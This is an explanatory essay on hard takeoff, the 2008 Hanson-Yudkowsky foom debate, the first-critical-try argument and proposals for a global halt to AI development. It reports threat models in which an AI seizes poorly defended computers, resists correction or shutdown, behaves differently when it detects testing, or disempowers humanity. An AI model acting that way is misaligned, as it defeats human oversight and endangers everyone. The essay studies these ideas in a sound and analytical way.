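# Hard takeoff, the first critical try and the case for halting AI development

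## What are hard takeoff, the first critical try and a halt?

Hard takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly and in a single step, perhaps inside one company. It is one of two older ideas behind a current proposal that governments halt the development of more capable AI everywhere until researchers know how to make it safe. The other is that developers must make such AI safe on the "first critical try", proponents' term for the first time a mistake would be fatal to humanity. Many researchers now expect AI to improve in small steps instead of a large one, though the steps may follow each other fast. They disagree about how this affects the case for a halt.

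The best-known advocate of stopping AI development is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and by MIRI's own account its original goal was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within three years Yudkowsky had come to think that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. His later blog posts gave rise to LessWrong, a community website that has hosted much of the argument about takeoff. Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014 and is now its president, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025). Her essay is a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. By then MIRI's leaders had lost confidence that technical research would succeed in time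 and had moved most of their effort to public warning and policy. Two months after the book, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at almost all mental tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same team, defines it somewhat more strictly, as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, since outdoing any single expert is easier than outdoing all of them organised into states, firms and armies.

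Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. An automated training process sets the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and these weights produce its behaviour. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or predict with certainty how the system would act in situations unlike its training.

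### Takeoff and its four properties

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers define its start and end differently. Tom Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measured from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. Barnett and Scher assume that going from about human level to superhuman will take less than a decade, and potentially much less. One participant in a LessWrong discussion preferred to measure from when senior government officials realize what is coming to when some set of AI systems could take over the world if they tried. That measure is useful because it identifies the period in which governments might do something drastic.

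Takeoffs can vary in four ways, which the usual terms conflate. The word "slow" has caused the most confusion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" as a name for a smooth one. The LessWrong essay *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that newcomers, including policymakers, will take the term to mean that there is plenty of time. The essay tentatively argues that a smooth takeoff would leave less time than an abrupt one, because AI would help with AI research throughout and each gain would feed the next. In an abrupt takeoff, nobody would put AI to serious use in AI development until near the end.

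Calendar speed is how long the takeoff lasts. It is separate from how soon the takeoff begins, which people in the field call "timelines".

A takeoff is continuous if each AI system is only somewhat more capable than the last, however quickly the systems follow one another. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that even a hard takeoff can be drawn as a continuous function in the mathematical sense, because any rise looks unbroken on a fine enough time scale. Continuity in takeoff instead depends on the gap in capability between one system that people have had a chance to study and the next. If an AI rewrote itself a thousand times overnight, it would have improved in increments, but its developers would have seen only the evening and morning versions.

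A takeoff is local if one project or system outgrows the rest of the world, rather than many projects advancing more or less together. A very fast takeoff is more likely to be local, because rivals have little time to catch up, but it need not be. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, that several AI systems could take off roughly in parallel even at a very high speed.

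Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that such a loop would drive. Barnett and Scher say the loop could run through software alone, chip design, chip manufacture or the whole economy. A loop that depends on factories would presumably be slower than one that runs entirely in software. A short takeoff doesn't require such a loop. A commenter on the LessWrong essay imagined that developers could reach superintelligence just by using more computing power, with the first AI able to transform the economy taking 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence taking 10^34. Developers who slightly more than tripled the computing power they use for training each year would get from the first to the second in one year. The takeoff would be short even though progress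 was smooth, and it could begin decades from now.

In the classical sense debated in 2008, a hard takeoff is very fast (hours to months), abrupt, and contained within one project, with recursive self-improvement as the usual cause. Usage has never been strict, though. *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on LessWrong, separates hard from soft takeoff by speed alone, which leaves no separate name for a takeoff that is fast and smooth.

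Speed and continuity need separate names because a takeoff can be fast but continuous, or slow but abrupt. Suppose a single score could measure capability, with 100 for a human expert and 1,000 for superintelligence. In a fast, continuous takeoff, a laboratory might finish a new system every week, each 5% more capable than the one before. Forty-eight such steps multiply the score by slightly more than ten, so the takeoff is over in about eleven months. In a slow, abrupt takeoff, nothing might improve for ten years, until a new method multiplies the score by 3.2, and after another ten years a further method might do the same. The score would go from 100 to 320 to 1,024, and the takeoff would last twenty years.

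Inspecting systems is hard on either curve. On the second curve, inspectors have a decade to examine each system but no examples between 100 and 320 to learn from. On the first, they have examples at every level, but if an inspection takes six months, the newest system at the end of it is about three and a half times as capable as the one being inspected. That gap is nearly the same size as the jump from 100 to 320, so small steps help only if people can learn as fast as the steps arrive.

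Policy can also cause abrupt jumps in AI capability. If a rule limits the size of training runs while unused chips and ideas accumulate, capability may jump once the rule ends. Researchers call this unused reserve an overhang, and it is a recurring concern about any temporary pause in AI development.

### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time an alignment failure would be irreversible for humanity. Developers may have built, tested and repaired any number of weaker systems before it, but if alignment fails this time, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

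The standard wording of the first critical try comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He defined the try as the point at which a system first operates at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. Whether a failure can be reversed depends on whether the AI, or set of AIs, has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. Neither definition mentions speed, a single AI or recursive self-improvement. In *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky rejected two common readings of the claim: that superintelligence would win instantly, and that people can learn nothing from earlier systems. Critics reply that gradual progress still changes what the claim means in practice.

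### A halt, a pause and a superintelligence ban

A halt is an enforced, worldwide stop to developing more capable general AI. It lasts until researchers can show that further development would be safe, however long that takes.

A pause ends on a set date. For example, an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A pause gives people time for a particular task, such as writing regulations or running tests, and development then resumes whether or not anyone has solved the alignment problem. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades, and they treat a short-term pause as an early phase of it, before a long-term moratorium.

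A halt would stop AI development at a lower level of capability than a ban on superintelligence would. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Read literally, such a ban would let companies build anything short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a way to implement the ban, but it would stop development much earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because they think AI with that ability could lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to control.

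The draft treaty would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models under the treaty, but developers could not train stronger ones.

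A ban that begins at superintelligence works only if someone can tell, before the last step, that the next system would be superintelligent. This is harder to tell if a takeoff happens in bigger or faster steps. A halt stops development well before that point, but it gives up the benefits of every safe system that developers could have built in between.

### Does the case for a halt need a hard takeoff?

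Some people think the argument for a halt fails if takeoff is continuous, others think it weakens, and others think it still stands. Much of their disagreement is about transfer, the degree to which lessons from weaker AI systems hold for systems that could disempower humanity.

The argument fails if the first answer is right. Collier holds that without some radical discontinuity it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, Collier thinks humanity gets more than one shot, because today's systems resemble later ones closely enough for work on them to be useful. The demand for international control of chips would then rest on assumptions that do not hold in a continuous takeoff, namely that there will be a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that it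 will improve its own code until the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. Someone who gives this answer can still think AI is dangerous and want it regulated.

The second answer is that the argument weakens. Collier moved towards this view in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, conceding that the review had overstated its point about the intelligence explosion. Collier wrote that the case for doom without a discontinuity is "maybe plausible" but not certain, and that a book arguing for an unacceptably high chance of extinction would have won Collier's agreement. A weaker premise can still support a strong policy if the stakes are high enough and the alternatives poor. The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, granted in the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could consistently put the risk of ruin at 10%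 and see a global moratorium as the only workable remedy, but he knew of nobody who held that view. Scher and colleagues come close to it. They think the risk is higher than 10%, but they also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards governments apply to nuclear power and other hazards.

Harms defends the third answer, that the argument stands. Harms points out that the book's takeover story deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much until after humanity has lost power, to show that the core argument does not require an intelligence explosion. Continuous progress can also be fast, and it can lead to an intelligence explosion. A weaker AI's failed attempt to seize control may teach its developers something, but it doesn't count as an extra try because it gives them no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms grants that a long,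 slow period with less dangerous systems would help developers prepare, but insists that the first critical try would still come at the end of it.

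## What was argued about hard takeoff in 2008?

The idea of an intelligence explosion is decades older than MIRI. Irving John Good, a British mathematician and former statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological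 Singularity* credits the paper with starting this line of thought.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or how long the work would take. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good only implied that the process would repeat, with each machine designing the next. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gains keep halving, there is no explosion, because total improvement levels off at about 21%. Good also set the starting point higher than he needed to. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), said that a feedback loop may begin once an AI is better at AI design than the programmers who built it, whatever its other abilities.

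Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over what fills the gap in Good's argument. In November and December 2008 they wrote dozens of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, continuing a shorter exchange from June. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself to enormous power.

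Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about one scenario, in which a single hand-coded AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

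### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution to foom

Yudkowsky began with the history of life. He described natural selection and human thought as optimisation, meaning a search that hits very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. An engineer can reliably build a car, even though shuffling a car's atoms at random would almost certainly not produce anything that travels. The rarer the target an optimiser can hit, the more powerful it is.

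Yudkowsky then distinguished the process that optimises from what it improves, and argued that in all the progress observed so far, the process itself had hardly changed. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats do not make natural selection work any better. Some innovations did change how selection worked, such as sex, which let it recombine genes from two parents, but he thought these were very rare. Similarly, human knowledge grows at an accelerating pace because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains making the discoveries are built like those of the first farmers.

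In his 2 December post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky pointed to the leap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, which share about 95% of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago. He raised the possibility that general intelligence has a threshold, past which a few last adjustments make a mind far more capable. He called this only a light suggestion, because a few million years is also enough time for many separate improvements to add up, and because programmers do not build AI the way evolution built brains. He put more weight on the growth of hominid brains, which became about five times larger over some five million years under roughly constant selection pressure. The later steps do not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. If improving a brain became drastically harder as the brain got better, one would expect to see signs of this before human level.

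Yudkowsky gave several reasons why progress might come in jumps. One is what he called a cascade, in which one improvement can open the way to the next. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guessed that the need to model other individuals led our ancestors to better models of themselves, and then to further gains. A process can also feed itself, like the reaction in a pile of uranium. Once the pile passes a certain size, each fission causes more than one further fission and the reaction runs away, though the physics is the same as in a smaller pile. Insight is a third source of jumps, because someone who grasps the regularities of a problem no longer has to search it blindly. The chess computer Deep Blue had to search exponentially more positions for each further step in strength, whereas human players seem to improve roughly in proportion to the time they study.

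The argument centred on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compared it to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, so that wealth compounds, rather than setting the interest aside as cash, which gives only linear growth. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thought would be improving the process that produces its improvements, which neither evolution nor science had done to any great extent. He expected such an AI either to stall because it was too weak to make useful changes, as a chimpanzee would if told to redesign its own brain, or to take off because each change made further changes easier. He thought anything in between very unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. A LessWrong summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* shortens the claim to "flatline, or FOOM". He expected the decisive jump when an AI could do AI theory at the level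 of the people who write the textbooks.

Yudkowsky argued that more hardware might also rescue a stalled AI. As a rough illustration, he imagined an AI on a thousand processors which calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then gains 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or legally renting a great many. Even if it uses the extra power so badly that it works only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and each later improvement applies to all the new machines at once. This was an early version of the overhang argument. Yudkowsky saw another overhang in chip speed, since chips ran at two billion cycles a second while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. If the world already had fast enough computers and lacked only the theory of how to make them think, discovering that theory could cause a very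 large jump in AI capability.

Yudkowsky gave separate grounds for thinking the takeoff could be local, meaning that a single project could go most of the way alone. He held that intelligence rests mostly on a few deep insights about architecture, which a small team might find. He thought a well-designed mind would need little data, so a handful of programmers could teach it at first and the internet could supply the rest. He also argued that thought scales better inside one mind than across several. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain between them as one human but can't think as well, and a thousand scientists who read a field's papers and talk to each other can't match one mind that has read them all. He added that an AI that seized the world's unprotected computers could defend them against later rivals. His model was the first self-copying molecule on the early Earth, which had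 no competitors to trade with or learn from and is the ancestor of every living thing.

### Hanson's reply: many small innovations

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to sell almost nothing, keep its improvements private, and use its tools to make better ones until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. If almost nothing would, then anyone who expects a small team with a self-improving AI to succeed in the same way needs to give some further reason.

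Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and gathered a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart was right that computers could help improve computer tools, and largely right about the tools themselves. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

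Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. The best answer to it, from a comment under his post *Recursion Magic*, is that what matters is how much of an improvement can go into making the next one, and a mouse contributes little to that. Computer science would probably not be far behind where it is if nobody had invented the mouse. I think this limits what the example can prove but doesn't refute Hanson's point. Engelbart's case shows that a self-improving loop can be real and still too weak to matter, but it doesn't show whether a loop running through the design of minds would be much stronger.

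Hanson based his own forecast on the study of economic growth. He saw steady growth broken by rare transitions to a faster mode: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about ten thousand, and industry about two hundred. If the pattern held, the next transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen to twenty years. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson was also forecasting very fast change. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

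Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a curve past the point where its cause changes. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the steady progress in computer chips. If minds that run a million times faster replaced them, he argued, the old curve would no longer predict progress. He found it absurd to predict the same monthly doubling whether the next great innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his figure was an average over the possible next innovations, and that he did not claim each would produce the same growth rate.

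Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimiser itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused the later accelerations. Hanson found that the three transitions raised growth by similar amounts. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates, because population and output are poor measures of how well a process searches. A wolf that hunts better, for instance, may use more energy, so the land can support fewer wolves.

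Yudkowsky conceded that his theory had many adjustable parameters, and Hanson remarked that someone who cannot connect his abstractions to the historical record needs other data to connect them to. Hanson kept asking for the main argument in a form he could criticise, and he titled one of his concluding posts "What Core Argument?". Other researchers had at least used Hanson's categories for decades. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he still held that the literature on economic growth comes closest to the broad growth in capability that a foom would involve. But those researchers had studied economies run by human brains, and Yudkowsky's case was about what happens when human brains no longer run them.

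### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about speed than the word "foom" suggests. In *What I Think If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the end of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later described Hanson as expecting a gradual process like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. That description fits how he expected innovations to accumulate but leaves out how fast he expected the economy to grow afterwards.

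They disagreed much more about locality. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he rejected, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture, and pull away from everybody else. Hanson thought the size of such a lead depends on how easily information leaks. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy what humans had learned. The first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because others could copy them.

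He worked this out for brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, which he expected to arrive before hand-coded AI. He thought dozens of groups would compete once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. The leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead and would want to start selling early, because the revenue would be too large to resist. It would depend on suppliers, regulators and customers, and rivals would pick up much of what it learned. The winner might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but would not rule the world.

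If output doubles every month, however, a project with a year's head start that grew at the same rate on its own would be some 4,000 times ahead, compared with a few per cent in today's economy. Hanson's picture therefore works only if the leader cannot grow that fast alone, presumably because it needs other people's innovations and markets. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that it would need them. He argued that a government could scan a few loyal and able experts, run millions of copies of them at high speed, and regularly restore the copies from old backups so that their loyalty did not fade. Hanson replied that copies of one person would quarrel, as twins and ideologues do, and that commercial projects would choose people for their earning power. Shulman doubted that any president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to companies.

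Speed still matters for locality, because a longer takeoff gives others more time to notice it or start their own. One commenter under *What I Think If Not Why* pointed out that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Someone replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but has been done before. Another commenter added that an AI improving at an accelerating rate would look unimpressive for most of its rise, so people might not recognise the danger while they could still act.

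### The mathematics of reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which asks what an AI gains by reinvesting its intelligence in itself. In its simplest form the question comes down to one equation:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the AI's capability on some scale, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent k measures how strongly current capability feeds into further improvement. If capability starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, the AI begins by improving at 10% a year, whatever the value of k.

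If k = 1/2, a system that becomes four times as capable improves itself only twice as fast. The square root of I rises by 0.05 a year, and capability grows with the square of time. Growth never stops, but the percentage rate keeps falling. If k = 1, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If k = 2, a system that becomes twice as capable improves itself four times as fast. 1/I then falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero after ten years, so I becomes infinite.

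| k | Capability after t years | After 1 year | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.103 | 43 years | 612 years |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.105 | 23 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.111 | 9 years | 9.99 years |

Physical limits would keep any real machine from becoming infinitely capable, but in *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky thought this makes no difference if the limits lie far above the human brain. The last row also supports the commenter who expected an unimpressive ascent. With k = 2, capability only doubles in the first five of the ten years, and it rises from 10 to 1,000 within the final year.

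The equation also exposes a weakness in "flatline or FOOM", because every value of k from 0 to 1 gives continued growth that neither stalls nor explodes. The speed of growth also depends on c. If c is a thousand times larger, even the k = 1/2 curve reaches 1,000 in about seven months, and if c is a hundred times smaller, the k = 2 explosion is a thousand years away. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made the same objection to Yudkowsky's own compound-interest equation, arguing that the growth constant can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he declined to make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky answered that he was claiming only that humans would find a narrow range of speeds comfortable, and that an AI's growth would probably be faster or slower than that. This is plausible, but it assumes that the possible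 speeds are spread widely and that nothing ties the AI to human speed. The second assumption is doubtful early on, when humans still do most of the research and make the parts.

The available data were not enough to determine k. After one year, the three curves in the table differ by less than one percentage point, so even careful measurements of an early self-improving AI would hardly distinguish them. No such AI existed to measure in 2008 or 2013. The historical examples were evolution improving brains and brains improving technology, and in neither case did the improvements feed back strongly into the process that produced them. If Yudkowsky was right that recursion is new, then past growth is not direct evidence of how strong its returns are.

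The value of k also depends on how one measures capability. For example, a chess program might search twice as many positions each year and gain the same number of rating points with each doubling. Its growth is then exponential (k = 1) when measured in positions searched, but linear (k = 0) when measured in rating points. General intelligence had no agreed unit, so there was no neutral way to choose a measure. The report ends by posing the whole matter as an open problem, and its announcement, *New report*, describes the proposed method for testing theories against history as tentative.

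The equation also doesn't settle the main disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because the variable I could stand for one AI in a basement or for the combined capability of the world economy. Hanson could accept a high k for the economy as a whole and still deny that any single project would have one.

### Friendly AI first

Yudkowsky wanted to meet the danger by building a benevolent AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. He had been working towards this since at least *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which describes the design features that such an AI would need. By the end of 2008 he regarded an unfriendly AI as the default result of a foom. He thought researchers with shallow insight would build a system that improved itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift in the process. Once it became clever enough to guarantee the effects of its changes to itself,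 it would lock in whatever values it then had.

The AI he wanted instead would be able to rewrite itself a billion times in a row without altering its goals. Its programmers would have it work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, rather than give it their own politics or idea of happiness. They would then have it replace itself with a program that had the most coherent support among those wishes. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". He warned that testing could not guarantee that the programmers had transferred the values correctly, and that a single mistake could be fatal.

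Hanson thought many people would see an attempt to build the first friendly AI as an act of war against them, however kind its makers' intentions. Yudkowsky considered that unfair, since the design was meant to keep the makers' wishes out. Their disagreement makes sense only if the takeoff is local, meaning that one AI outgrows the rest of the world. That AI could stop anyone from building an unfriendly rival, which was the reason to be first. In an economy where many systems grow together, the first friendly AI would not have that power.

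The case for halting AI development requires more premises than hard takeoff. In Muehlhauser and Helm's version of the usual argument, a self-improving AI could become too powerful for humans to stop, and if its goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous. Someone could accept this and conclude that the most careful team should hurry. To conclude that development should stop, they must also believe that no team is likely to solve the problem of the AI's goals before somebody sets off a takeoff, so that hurrying only brings the disaster closer. They must think the extra time would be useful, either because researchers can make progress on safety without building more capable AI or because the extra years are worth having in themselves. And the benefits people would give up while they wait must be worth less than the reduction in risk.

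A halt must also be enforceable, and the 2008 picture of hard takeoff suggests that enforcement would be difficult. If a small team with a few deep insights and a thousand ordinary processors could start a hard takeoff, inspectors could not be expected to find every such team, and a ban would mostly restrain the people careful enough to obey it. A halt becomes practical only if dangerous AI needs something that governments can find and count, such as very large numbers of specialised chips.

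## What does the first-critical-try argument say?

A careful team might align its AI before anyone built a dangerous one, so proponents of a halt need a reason to expect even careful teams to fail. The first-critical-try argument is that engineers usually learn what works by watching things break and trying again, but they could not do this with a dangerous AI.

### How the claim developed

Yudkowsky (2006) set out the idea before the phrase existed, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He was criticising Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky argued that while such a machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligent version might instead cover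 the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if those satisfied the same recogniser. The system would seem to work throughout development, and by the time the flaw showed, it would be clever enough to stop its programmers from correcting it.

Yudkowsky compared this to a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network correctly classified every photograph the researchers had held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. Even so, the story illustrates how a test can miss a flaw when it shares an accidental feature with the training.

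Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it looked as if humanity would get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. According to *Reason*'s review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he concluded that developers must work out how to control such an AI before they turn it on, because it would resist. The AI could do so whether it had taken a day or a decade to become that capable.

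The phrase "first critical try" comes from the third item of AGI Ruin, Yudkowsky's 2022 list, where he gave five examples of an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. One can build molecular machinery and has its developers' permission to do so. Another lacks permission but can get onto the internet and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. A third can operate people like machinery and has any two-way channel to them. A fourth could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked, and a fifth could improve itself until it matched one of the earlier examples.

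In the same item, Yudkowsky granted that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand. He also thought that with unlimited retries, researchers would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. The next item adds a deadline. He expected that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought that either a single try with no deadline or a deadline with unlimited safe retries would be terrifying by historical standards. A halt would relax the deadline but would not give anyone a second try.

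In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares described the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that this wording tacitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything below it. The book's story encourages that reading, because an AI called Sable develops its own goals at a distinct moment. A commenter replied that the gap is between failures people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if AI crosses that gap gradually, people must still generalise from one side to the other.

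Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the argument in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). He complained that AI researchers kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot", and suggested "irretrievability" as a name that would be harder to misinterpret.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out formally, but these texts together support a version with five premises:

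1. Some AI system, or set of systems, will be able to disempower humanity. (Empirical.)
2. A bad enough alignment failure in such a system cannot be undone. (Nearly true by definition.)
3. Before that point, developers can have tested their alignment methods only where failure was survivable. (Nearly true by definition.)
4. Conditions where failure is fatal differ from those tests in ways that affect whether the methods work. (Mostly empirical.)
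5. People understand AI too poorly to bridge the difference by reasoning about it in advance. (Empirical.)

If all five hold, anyone who builds such a system with methods like today's will probably fail, and nobody will be able to correct the failure.

The claim that AI will be able to disempower humanity is a forecast. It would be false if AI progress stalled permanently, or if people could always defend themselves against any collection of AIs. Some people hope that rival superintelligences would police each other, but Yudkowsky answers that everyone would still die if this failed.

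The failure is irreversible almost by definition, since people who have lost control of an AI cannot take it back for repair. A lot depends on "bad enough", though. One commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out that a misaligned AI might cheat at its tasks or misapply what it had learned without wanting power, and that people could survive this. Yudkowsky accepts that some mistakes with superintelligence would be survivable but denies that this changes the core idea. But to conclude that a failure would probably be fatal, one also has to believe that a misaligned AI would probably use its advantage against people, and the argument about tries gives no reason to believe that.

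The restriction to survivable tests follows from the word "first". If developers run a system capable of taking over and it behaves well, they have passed the first critical try, but they had to prepare for it with weaker systems or in settings that prevented a takeover. The same limit applies to training, because developers cannot teach an AI to avoid killing everyone by letting it do so and marking the result as wrong.

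The tests also differ from the real case by definition in at least one way, because the dangerous AI could win a conflict with humanity and the AIs in the tests could not. Whether this affects behaviour is an empirical question. Yudkowsky compares the tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Even if the person gets no cleverer in between, they can tell when stealing would be worthwhile. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a related point in the comments. Engineers can test a rocket with a dummy of about the same mass as an astronaut, because the rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is in a test. An AI might notice the substitution and behave differently. Kokotajlo also listed more ordinary differences. A new model may combine several changes that its developers tested only separately, and an AI running a whole research programme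 may come across ideas that change its mind about what to do.

Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to leave the atmosphere was very much a first try, but sending new astronauts to the space station in the eleventh of a series of identical capsules is hardly one. The dispute over transfer is largely about where a superintelligence would fall on this scale.

The premise about poor understanding could stop being true as the science advances. In 2006 Yudkowsky compared some AI researchers to alchemists, who could not explain why a recipe should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. He makes the same comparison with the builders of today's language models. But he has never held that alignment is impossible. In AGI Ruin he guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. The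 2026 essay also denies that he ever wanted to derive safety from theory without experiments.

A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open in their book: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. All three concern the argument's empirical premises, so someone can accept that there will be a first critical try, which is almost true by definition, and still think that humanity will probably succeed at it.

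### Viking 1, the Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

The 2026 essay supports the argument with three main cases. Yudkowsky uses each to illustrate what he calls a curse, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will.

Viking 1 illustrates inaccessibility. NASA launched the probe in August 1975, and its lander worked on Mars for six years before the battery began to degrade seriously. No technician could reach it, but its engineers had anticipated problems and designed it to accept software updates by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

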